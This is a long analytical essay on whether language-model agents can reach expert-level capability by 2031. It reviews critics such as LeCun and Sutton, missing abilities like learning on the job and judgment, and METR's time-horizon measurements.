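In a survey for a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Critics of language models quote this figure most often. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), a panel of 24 experienced researchers worked on the report from summer 2024 and also sought the views of the wider community. The researcher Teun van der Weij notes that the survey had 475 respondents,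 of whom 67% worked in academia and 19% in companies.

Those words refer only to scale. A researcher who expects someone to give language models a proper long-term memory next year, and thinks AGI will follow, could answer "unlikely", and so could a colleague who thinks the whole approach is hopeless. The wording also covers every current approach, not only language models.

The 76% may not represent all 475 people either. Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. AAAI (2025) warns about this self-selection. Respondents also answered more than a year before AI began solving famous open problems in mathematics.

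Other parts of the report sound less gloomy. The chapter on AI with a body suggests that researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks for human-level performance, and finds no intrinsic obstacle so far. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that more than 60% of respondents thought human-like reasoning would need a large symbolic component, meaning explicit rules and logic. This view is compatible with keeping the language model and adding the symbolic component to it.

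### What the rivals want to build

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The company is building "world models", which predict the next state of the world from its current state and an action (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*). An agent with a good world model can simulate several plans and choose the one that reaches its goal.

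LeCun spent about ten years trying to learn such models by predicting video pixel by pixel, and says he essentially failed. Most details of a video are unpredictable. In *AI for the Real World*, he gave the example of a pen balanced on a hand to the investor Gamble, whose firm has put money into AMI. The pen will certainly fall when you let go, but nobody can say which way.

His solution, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), makes its predictions in a more abstract form. A network E, the encoder, turns the present observation x and a later observation y into compact descriptions. A second network P predicts the later description from the earlier one and the action a. In a simple version, training reduces the error

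‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖².

The encoder can leave out whatever nobody could predict, such as the direction in which the pen falls. The difficult part is preventing "collapse", where the encoder gives everything the same description and the error drops to zero even though the model has learned nothing.

LeCun's best-known argument against relying on text is a calculation about children. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye has roughly a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte per second, so the brain has received

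16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10^14 bytes.

That is roughly as much data as the text used to pretrain a large language model, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. But each moment of vision is mostly like the last, so the byte count overstates how much there is to learn, and children born blind grow up intelligent without any of this data. Leading developers also no longer train on text alone.

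He rejects outright the idea that scale is enough. In a May 2025 interview quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that "just scaling up LLMs" won't do it. He mostly rejects the foundation claim too. When Gamble asked him whether today's models will lead to human-level intelligence, he answered "Absolutely no", and he expects language to become an interface to some other system that does the thinking.

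Sutton's complaint is different. He objects that language models stop learning once training ends, because their connection strengths then stay fixed however many people they talk to. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student and co-founder of the company Oak Lab, argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent. Anything an agent knows is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Human text is finite, and Sutton calls training on artificially generated data "a big mistake" because a simulated world is tiny beside the real one. Javed adds that people still have to decide which data are any good.

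Amii's *The OaK Architecture* proposes a design in which every component keeps learning. Each connection has its own learned step size, which controls how much a new experience changes it. The agent also builds its own abstractions. It constructs a feature of its experience, sets itself the subtask of attaining that feature, learns a behaviour that attains it, learns what that behaviour leads to, and uses this knowledge to plan.

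Sutton has called language models a "dead end" for superintelligence, as The Tech (2026) reported when he lectured at MIT in May. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in 2025 for *Richard Sutton*, takes him to be denying the foundation claim, on the grounds that agents that learn on the job as animals do won't need a special training phase, which will make the present approach obsolete. Sutton was less absolute with Sequoia, saying that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence and that, in principle, prior knowledge and new learning needn't conflict. If engineers can keep that quarter and add the rest, he and the supporters of the foundation claim disagree less than "dead end" suggests.

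François Chollet and Gary Marcus propose a smaller break with current methods. Chollet devised the ARC puzzles, which test whether a system can work out a new rule from a few examples. His company, Ndea, uses neural networks to guide program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that explains the examples. Marcus has argued for decades for combining neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Both think scaling alone is not enough, but either design could include a language model. A language model that writes proofs in Lean and has Lean's kernel check them is already roughly the kind of hybrid Marcus recommends, so he can fairly claim some credit for AI's mathematical results in 2026.

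Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. He expected the current approach to keep improving but still fall short, because models generalise far worse than people do. He therefore rejects the claim that scale alone is enough. It is hard to say whether he also rejects the foundation claim, because he has disclosed so little about his own plans.

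Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, clearly rejects the claim that language models are on the path. He thinks the brain uses a fairly simple set of learning algorithms that nobody has yet reproduced, and that language models will never become AGI as he uses the term. He also thinks an AI built on those algorithms could need much less compute than today's language models.

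### Why the weaker claims are hard to deny

To deny the foundation claim, one has to argue that nothing anyone could add to a language model would be enough, including things nobody has thought of. Most criticisms don't show this because they concern a language model on its own. LeCun, for example, objects that a pure language model produces an answer piece by piece without searching for a good one. He grants that some systems generate many candidates and use another network to pick the best, but says that these are no longer pure language models and that their search is very primitive. That may be true, but developers can improve the search, and an objection to the pure model doesn't establish a limit on how much.

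The foundation claim becomes trivial if any future system containing a language model counts. Even LeCun's own design might count, since people will want to talk to it. A reasonable test would be to remove the language model from the finished system. If the system can no longer do most of its work, the language model was the foundation, but if it has only lost the ability to converse, LeCun was right.

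The helper claim is harder still to deny, and LeCun has conceded much of it. He told Gamble that language models work very well in coding and mathematics, because reasoning in those two fields is more or less the manipulation of symbols. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported for the Korean outlet iNews24 that he made the same exception in Seoul in October 2026, when he said that AI otherwise replays knowledge people have already accumulated. He regards the two fields as narrow, but they make up a large part of AI research, including research on world models, since a JEPA is a program that minimises a mathematical expression. An agent that could only do coding and mathematics would still be useful at AMI Labs, though people might have to decide which experiments were worth running.

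Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, makes a similar concession from a more hostile position. He was surer than ever that language models would not scale to AGI, and compared them to an unimaginably large flowchart that imitates a general intelligence without being one. Yet he gave a total chance of about 20% to scenarios in which language models do scale to a transformative technology or even kill everyone, perhaps by first automating AI research. He denies that such a system would have the internal structure of a general intelligence, but it would still count as a smarter-than-human agent if it did the work of one.

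### The case for a dead end

Hubert Dreyfus compared the AI researchers of his day to a man who climbs a tree and reports steady progress towards the moon. His reports are true, since each branch does bring him closer, but the tree ends somewhere, and he can't tell where from how fast he is climbing.

Ruthenis offers a real example in Cyc, a project to build a general intelligence by typing in what people know. Its staff interviewed experts and wrote their rules of thumb into the system, hoping that it would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. Cyc grew to 30 million assertions, which took $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. The number of assertions doubled about every six years. At that rate it would reach 100 million in 2032, and Cyc's makers hoped that with that many it would know as much as a typical person. Hardly anyone now expects this exponential trend to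 end in AGI.

Ruthenis thinks the language model industry is repeating this on a larger scale. Companies pay doctors, mathematicians and programmers to write questions, worked answers and practice environments, and the models then improve at whatever the experts covered. If that accounts for most of the progress, it will stall on anything the experts haven't covered.

This is the best argument against the foundation claim, and its strength depends on what one measures. Cyc's curve showed how much people had put into the system, not what it could do. The equivalent for language models would be a chart of spending on training data, which shouldn't be taken as evidence of approaching AGI. A proof of an open problem is different, because no expert could have supplied the answer. Ruthenis wrote in September 2025, before the most striking of those proofs. His comparison remains more persuasive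 for work that nobody can check automatically, where developers rely heavily on human examples and judgments.

Dreyfus's comparison doesn't apply to the helper claim, because a tool that writes code is useful to whoever is designing the next kind of AI, while climbing a tree contributes nothing to building a rocket.

A critic can still answer that language models hurt rival approaches more than they help them, by taking the people and money that a better idea needs. LeCun warned in January 2026 that the industry's focus on language models risks stalling the development of genuinely intelligent systems, according to a summary by NYU (2026), where he is a professor. He also told Manyika that industry research is too "corralled", and that companies slow themselves down by keeping their results secret. For years he has advised young researchers who want to build the next generation of AI not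 to work on language models.

The worry about money is the weaker half of this. Suppose unconventional approaches used to get 20% of research spending and now get 5%, while the total has grown tenfold. They would still have two and a half times as much money as before. LeCun's billion-dollar round suggests that investors excited by AI will also fund alternatives to the leading method, at least when a famous scientist is raising the money. Gamble mentions that Google DeepMind and Nvidia, both heavily invested in the current boom, have world-model projects too. Less famous people with odder ideas may well find it harder to get funding.

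Talent is scarcer, since the supply of first-rate researchers can't grow tenfold in a few years. If the decisive idea needs a few hundred of them and nearly all are busy improving chatbots, the boom could delay it. But the boom could also draw the student who has the idea into the field. Nobody has good evidence on which effect is larger, so these considerations don't justify confidently denying the helper claim.

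### Another route is not the same as a later date

Most critics who call language models a dead end don't conclude that AGI must be far off, though many people who hear the claim do. LeCun's date in the table comes from a January 2026 appearance at Davos, as summarised in Stellar Moments' *Yann LeCun* (2026), and Sutton's comes from the blog essay *The Bitter Return*.

| Critic | What he mainly denies | Date he gives for AGI or something close to it |
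|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Foundation | Within about ten years (2026) |
| Sutton | Foundation, with some concessions | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| Chollet | Scale alone | About five years (2025) |
| Marcus | Scale alone | Perhaps ten or twenty years (2025) |
| Sutskever | Scale alone | Five to twenty years (2025) |
| Byrnes | Foundation | Median somewhat later than 2032 (2025) |

Sutton's figure for 2030 is two and a half times the one-in-ten threshold. Even a median of 2040, about the middle of Marcus's range, implies a 22% chance by the end of 2031 if the chance is the same each year. These numbers should be discounted somewhat, because most concern human-level AI, which is easier to reach, and Sutton has described his as the chance that we will *understand* intelligence by then. Several of these men also run companies built on the ideas they predict will work. *The Bitter Return* notes that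 Sutton's design still has an admitted obstacle with no known solution, though Sutton now says that one old problem with continual learning, losing earlier knowledge as new knowledge comes in, is "totally curable".

Past cases are a poor guide to how long a new method might take, because some advances took a few years and others took decades. OpenAI published the first GPT in 2018, and seven years later language models were winning gold medals at the mathematics olympiad. But the mathematical core of today's training method dates from 1970, and it took about four decades to transform image recognition. LeCun recalls that nearly every phone's speech recognition ran on neural networks within 18 months of the first papers showing an improvement, but he also says that an idea can take thirty years to become an industry.

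Byrnes thinks people should measure the time a new approach takes to reach smarter-than-human AI from when it begins to look impressive, and he guesses that the remaining time would be two years or less. The approach may have spent decades in obscure papers before that. LeCun also expects the breakthroughs to appear in papers that nobody notices until someone demonstrates their power five years later, but he dismisses the idea that a handful of people working in secret could build smarter-than-human AI.

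Suppose someone is certain that language models can't reach expert level, but thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody has already published the right idea and a 20% chance that such an idea would reach expert level by the end of 2031. That makes 10%, not counting any idea that appears after today. With 25% and 10% instead, the total is 2.5%, which is a clear denial. Those lower numbers are defensible, but they are judgments about how fast a new method could develop and don't follow from any flaw in language models.

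A new method would also start with advantages that language models didn't have in 2018: enormous data centres, mature software for training networks across thousands of chips, and a large workforce that knows how to use both. Mowshowitz argues that forecasts of AI progress already include the discovery of new methods. He quotes the management scholar Ethan Mollick, who observes that sixty years of exponential growth in chip density came from a series of new approaches, each adopted as an older one reached its limits.

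How much of the existing chips and software a new approach could reuse depends on its design. LeCun's JEPA should be able to reuse nearly all of it, because it trains neural networks on large collections of recorded data, which is what those chips and software are for. Sutton's agents may be able to reuse less, because they are meant to learn from their own experience as it happens, while today's chips get much of their speed from processing huge batches of examples at once. If the missing idea is more like Sutton's than LeCun's, engineers may have to rebuild a good deal before they can scale it up. A sceptic would then have a real reason to go from claiming that smarter-than-human AI will arrive by another route to claiming that it will arrive later.

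## The abilities that current agents lack

Critics of language models have a stronger case when they name one ability that expert work requires and agents lack than when they object to the overall design. Critics who argue this way can accept everything AI has done in mathematics. Their argument has three steps.

1. Matching top experts at virtually all cognitive work requires some ability X.
2. Current agents lack X, or have far too little of it.
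3. Developers are unlikely to give agents enough of X by the end of 2031.

The argument that smarter-than-human agents won't arrive soon because current agents lack some ability X can fail in three ways. Expert performance may not require X, just as a chess program doesn't need to read its opponent's face. Agents may be gaining X fast enough to have it soon. Or something else may do for agents what X does for people, as a written file partly replaces memory.

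To count as a denial, the argument has to be fairly strong. Take the forecaster who multiplied the four premises and got 20%, and suppose that forecast ignored X. Let q be the probability that X is necessary and nothing can replace it, and r the probability that, in that case, developers fail to supply it in time. The forecast drops to

0.2 × (1 − qr).

This is below one in ten only if qr is more than 0.5. For someone who is 70% sure of each half, qr is 0.49, so the result is just above one in ten.

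One sceptic lists six unsolved research problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The sceptic says that language models have made no progress on any of them, and that AGI is therefore very unlikely within five to ten years. Agents would have to get past all six, and the chance of that depends partly on how much the problems overlap. If each had an 80% chance of being solved or turning out not to matter, and the six were independent, the chance for all of them would be 0.8^6, or about 26%. Overlap would make it higher, because an agent that learned well from a few examples would probably also learn better on the job and cope better with the unfamiliar. The list leaves out judgment and physical action, which critics mention at least as often.

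### Learning on the job

In June 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that language models can't improve on the job as people do. A new employee may be nearly useless in the first month and hard to replace by the sixth. Patel had tried using models for podcast tasks such as rewriting transcripts and choosing clips, and rated them about five out of ten. His complaint was that they didn't get better. He could rewrite the prompt, but he couldn't coach a model as he would a human editor, who notices what the audience likes and gradually improves.

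He compared this to teaching the saxophone. A pupil normally learns by blowing, hearing an awful noise and adjusting. Suppose instead that you sent each pupil away after one attempt and wrote instructions for the next, who had never touched a saxophone. You could refine the instructions for years without producing a musician. People who improve a model's work by prompting are in much the same position, because prompting doesn't change the model's connection strengths.

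The obvious substitute is to let agents keep notes, which many already do. A model that can take in a million tokens can read about 750,000 words at once. Someone who reads or hears 100 words a minute for eight hours a day takes in about 6 million words in six months of work, so the notes would have to compress that experience by a factor of eight. That doesn't sound hopeless, given how much people forget, but Patel worried about what would be lost. Much of what an experienced employee knows never gets put into words, and he described a coding agent that undid a hard-won improvement because its summary no longer included the reason for it.

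Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains open language models, replied that August that models with much more context, and more skill at using it, would appear to learn on the job even if their connection strengths didn't change. An employer would need only that appearance of learning. Notes probably work well for facts, such as who approves invoices, and less well for skills. Developers can also train each new model on the experience of many copies of the last one. No human employee can learn that way, but it does little to teach a model the habits of one office.

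Even in 2025, Patel did not deny the claim about 2031. He gave a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work, and he expected very rapid progress after that, because copies could pool what they learned. If the chance is the same each year, 50% by the end of 2032 implies about 45% by the end of 2031.

By November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, though he had not seen models start to learn on the job. He explains this forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says that models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. What changed was his view of the third step of the argument, how long the ability to learn on the job will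 take to arrive.

AI's results in mathematics persuaded Patel that AI could take over AI research while still lacking abilities a video editor needs. He quotes Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. Mathematicians value those abilities because they want to understand mathematics, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, which they can measure. Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, and he expects the missing abilities to arrive along with it.

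Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can't game. Patel answers that good general measures exist, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts written before 1700 could work out general relativity. Both are sensible measures, but neither is much like working in an office for six months. Lambert (2026) makes a related objection in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering of large training runs, which will make experiments far easier, but he doubts that this will make the models very different in nature. If learning on the job requires a different kind of model, easier experiments might not be enough to find it.

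Learning on the job therefore remains the best candidate for X. Expert work clearly requires it, and it is uncertain whether notes can replace it. The argument that AI agents will gain this ability soon depends heavily on how far AI can automate AI research.

### Learning from few examples

Pretraining a large model takes the equivalent of 400,000 years of reading, which is 20,000 times as long as a 20-year-old has been alive. Game-playing systems have also used a lot of data. DeepMind's AlphaStar was trained on 971,000 recorded human games of StarCraft II before it started playing against itself. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of nonstop play.

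The human genome is too small for evolution to have done our pretraining for us, as people sometimes suggest. It has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 750 megabytes, and most of it has nothing to do with the brain. Brains must have a more efficient way of learning, and nobody knows how to copy it.

It's unclear whether agents need more data-efficient pretraining. Developers pay for pretraining once, and every copy of the model benefits. Afterwards, the relevant measure is how many examples the trained model needs to learn something new, which can be very few. Google's *Gemini 1.5* (2024) describes a test with Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. Given a grammar book, a word list and a few hundred example sentences, the model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials.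 The claim that language models have made no progress on data efficiency is therefore true, at most, of pretraining.

The gap could still matter in work where examples are scarce and reading about the subject isn't enough, such as negotiating with a particular government. In such work, the gap is hard to distinguish from the problem of learning on the job.

### Judgment when feedback is slow

A computer can't check a choice of research direction the way it can check a proof, because it may take a year to find out whether the choice was good. METR tried to measure this kind of judgment in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR's researchers to score. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom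 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests from the design task useful, but also that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes this to mean that the newest designs are promising but not yet usable. On that reading, a design could pass as competent work without being worth the time to run, as is true of many human proposals.

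Tests of individual models also suggest that agents are weaker at open-ended work than at tasks whose results are easy to check. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model chose poor measures of success and gave weight to the wrong information. In September, METR (2026) found that its successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. OpenAI has also found that its models do worse on the work its employees give them than on METR's older tasks, which are easier to check.

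Experts need judgment, but people can overrate how much of it they have. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that it becomes trustworthy only in fairly regular environments where people get good feedback. Where feedback is slow and noisy, human experts also learn badly, and an agent only has to match them. METR's two tasks suggest that agents don't yet do so.

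An agent with mediocre judgment can sometimes make up for it by trying a thousand ideas and keeping the best, if experiments need few resources and their results are easy to measure. This might work for much of AI research, but it won't work for a company deciding whether to enter a new market, because the company can only decide once.

It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. Models have gone from clearly below the bar to just above it in a year, but Faisal notes that there are few judgment tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. A sceptic can reasonably argue that judgment is the missing ability, as long as they don't claim that models have made no progress on it.

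### Reliability

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever told Patel that if language models turned out to be an economic disappointment, the most likely reason would be that people still had to check everything. He compared them to self-driving cars, which seemed able to do everything long before anyone could trust them. Google began its self-driving project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the public only in 2020, so getting from mostly right to nearly always right can take a decade.

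Checking can do some of the work of reliability. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its answers right, and a second agent catches 95% of the wrong ones without rejecting any that are right. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

0.1 × 0.05 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 0.6%.

But if the second agent has the same blind spots as the first and catches only half of the mistakes, the share is about 5%. Two copies of one model may well share blind spots, and market research has no automatic checker like Lean.

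*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their models can handle in ordinary work with 80% success. Faisal reports these estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, whereas extrapolating from benchmarks would give several hours. The estimates may be too low for work in general, because people inside an AI company may hand over unusually messy tasks, and they know things the model has not been told. Still, an agent that fails one in five 15-minute tasks would need a lot of supervision.

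In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick calls Anthropic's newest models "almost" AGI by a definition limited to intellectual work on a computer. He finds that they still fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. That is progress, though subtler mistakes may be harder for a checker to catch.

### New situations

The sceptic's list gives MuZero, another DeepMind system, as an example of poor generalisation. MuZero could play 57 Atari games but would have been unable to play a 58th. ARC-AGI-3, François Chollet's latest test, targets this weakness. The player gets a small game without instructions and has to work out by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people who are also new to the game. When the test came out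 in March 2026, people could finish every game, but leading models scored below 1%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had scored 99.9% by October. The software company MindStudio points out that Astra ran with an adapter, which let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next, and that OpenAI's chart compares it with older models tested under less favourable conditions. The comparison exaggerates the speed of the improvement, but not the level Astra reached, since products built on Astra normally keep its reasoning too. MindStudio also reports that the team behind the test called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but warned that it doesn't prove general intelligence.

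Chollet published his original puzzles in 2019, and it took five years for a model to reach human level on them. With ARC-AGI-3, it took about seven months. Anyone who said in March that language models couldn't handle unfamiliar games has to drop that claim or explain why these games were a poor test of it.

The second option has some merit. Each game is small, has fixed rules and shows the player when they have won, so developers can build thousands of similar games for practice. Commercial video games are longer and stranger. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation to take longer than many of his colleagues do, predicts that AI will be able to beat any game on the Steam store by 2027, which suggests he thinks it can't yet. An unfamiliar workplace is less regular than any game, because people there change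 the rules and may disagree about what counts as success.

### Planning, video and physical action

Hierarchical planning means breaking a task into smaller tasks, and those into smaller ones still. To make a sandwich, you have to get bread, which means walking to the kitchen, which means avoiding obstacles on the way. Agents now do a good deal of this. Faisal reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and a week's programming has to be divided into smaller tasks. Researchers such as Yann LeCun could answer that the agents are borrowing plans from human text and haven't learned to form their own levels of abstraction. Borrowed plans are good enough for familiar kinds of work, so a year-long project in a new field would be a better test of whether agents can form their own.

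Learning from video has also improved. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which LeCun worked on at Meta, describes a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. With no further training, the model could plan how an arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories that weren't in its training data, though this is still far short of what a toddler can do.

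Agents that work on a computer need vision mainly to read the screen. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that the tasks models could handle were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because the models saw poorly. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary programs, OpenAI reports that Astra completes 72.6% of tasks at roughly 40 minutes each, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's estimate and the OSWorld scores aren't directly comparable, but poor vision no longer looks like a good reason to expect decades of delay.

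Current agents are poor at physical tasks, but this is mostly irrelevant to the claim. In the same January note, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle only about two minutes' worth of making coffee in the real world. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. The claim concerns work that a person could do remotely, and a chemist who works remotely also relies on someone else to handle the equipment. Clumsy robots would limit what smarter-than-human agents could change, and how fast, but they wouldn't prevent such agents from existing.

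### Whole projects

Real jobs require most of these abilities at once. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) measures how often agents can complete freelance work from beginning to end. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

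When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, and that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

The rise was so steep partly because one bad component can make a whole project fail. Suppose each project has ten parts, all of which have to be good enough, and that the parts succeed or fail independently. A score of 2.5% then corresponds to a success rate of 69% on each part, since 0.69^10 ≈ 0.025, and a score of 41.3% corresponds to about 92%. So the failure rate per part fell from 31% to about 8% over those 13 months. To finish 90% of projects, agents would have to reduce it to about 1%, which is a proportionally larger improvement.

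The index is strong evidence against the claim that AI only does well on exam questions. But it leaves out work that involves dealing with the client or being part of a team. Every project comes with a complete brief, and no client returns six months later to ask for something in the same style. An agent could therefore score 100% without being able to learn on the job.

The research group Epoch AI has tested AI on the work its own staff do. In February, one of its researchers tried AI on tasks from his job, and it failed them all, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. By October, Epoch had built a broader set of tasks that staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Models had to gather the context for themselves, and the best of them met 65% of the requirements on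 average. A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. An agent that meets two-thirds of the requirements may save its employer some time, but somebody still has to find out which ones it missed and do that work.

### What would show that a gap is lasting

If agents lack an ability in December 2026, that is weak evidence that they will still lack it in 2031. The evidence is stronger if scores on an unchanged, private set of tasks stay flat over several generations of models while scores on verifiable work keep rising. The set has to be large. If METR's staff had rejected 20 designs out of 20, the true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 rejections out of 100, the upper limit would be 3%.

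A problem is also more likely to last if many well-funded teams have tried to solve it with different methods than if nobody has worked on it much. For learning on the job, a fair experiment would put an agent in one job for six months with whatever notes, tools and retraining its developers liked, then compare it with a fresh copy and with a person who started on the same day. If the experienced agent did no better than the fresh copy, and this was still true after two or three more generations of models, the substitutes would have failed and Patel's 2025 argument would be very strong. It would be stronger still if automated researchers had by then spent a year on the problem and made no progress.

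Erdil's predictions for 2027 offer an earlier check. If the best agents still can't beat an arbitrary commercial game by the end of that year, the result on ARC-AGI-3 will look narrower than it does now. Erdil also has considerable doubts about these abilities without denying that smarter-than-human agents could arrive soon. His median for full automation is 2040, yet he gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029.

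## What the trend in task length shows

Whether agents can close their remaining gaps by 2031 depends on how fast they are improving. The most widely used measure of their progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it usually finishes them several times faster.

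Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Many people consider the resulting curve the best single piece of evidence that smarter-than-human agents could arrive soon, and critics have attacked nearly every part of it.

### How METR computes a time horizon

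METR starts with a set of tasks, 228 in the version it introduced in January 2026. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person a few seconds. Most of the others are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier, that take a person between a minute and about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result as a pass or a fail.

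METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it relied on an expert's figure instead.

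The AI attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the chance of success on a task of length t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

METR fits h and β separately for each AI. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% horizon. A larger β means that the success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The formula depends only on the ratio of t to h, so going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten to twenty. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). In a March research note, METR (2026) put h at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. Its 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6.

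Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the release dates are not used in the fitting. Nothing in the method forces the points to show exponential growth.

### From a working week to a working year

The doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version, gives 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024. In the November update, which added much longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues estimated it at about 3.6 months. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold.

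Some of this apparent acceleration depends on which tasks METR includes. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old set of tasks and 131 on the new one, although the two sets overlap heavily.

The best models can now finish some tasks that take a person a working week, or 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours. Getting from one to the other takes

log₂(2,000/40) = log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 doublings.

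If the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, AI agents would reach a 2,000-hour horizon about 20 months after December 2026, in August 2028. If it returns to the old trend of seven months, they would reach it after about 40 months, in spring 2030. For a 2,000-hour horizon to stay out of reach until after 2031, the doubling time would have to average nearly 11 months, about three times what it is now. A sceptic therefore has to expect growth even slower than the old trend.

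### Success half the time, or four times in five

Few employers would want a worker who fails at half of all tasks, so the 80% horizon may matter more. Yann LeCun's argument about errors that add up makes a definite prediction about it. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour's worth of work, its success rate is p(t) = 2^(−t/h), and the 80% horizon is

h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h,

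or about a third of the 50% horizon.

The data don't fit a constant failure rate well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. With a constant failure rate, the 80% figure would have been 44 minutes. For Opus 4.6, it would have been nearly four hours, more than three times METR's estimate.

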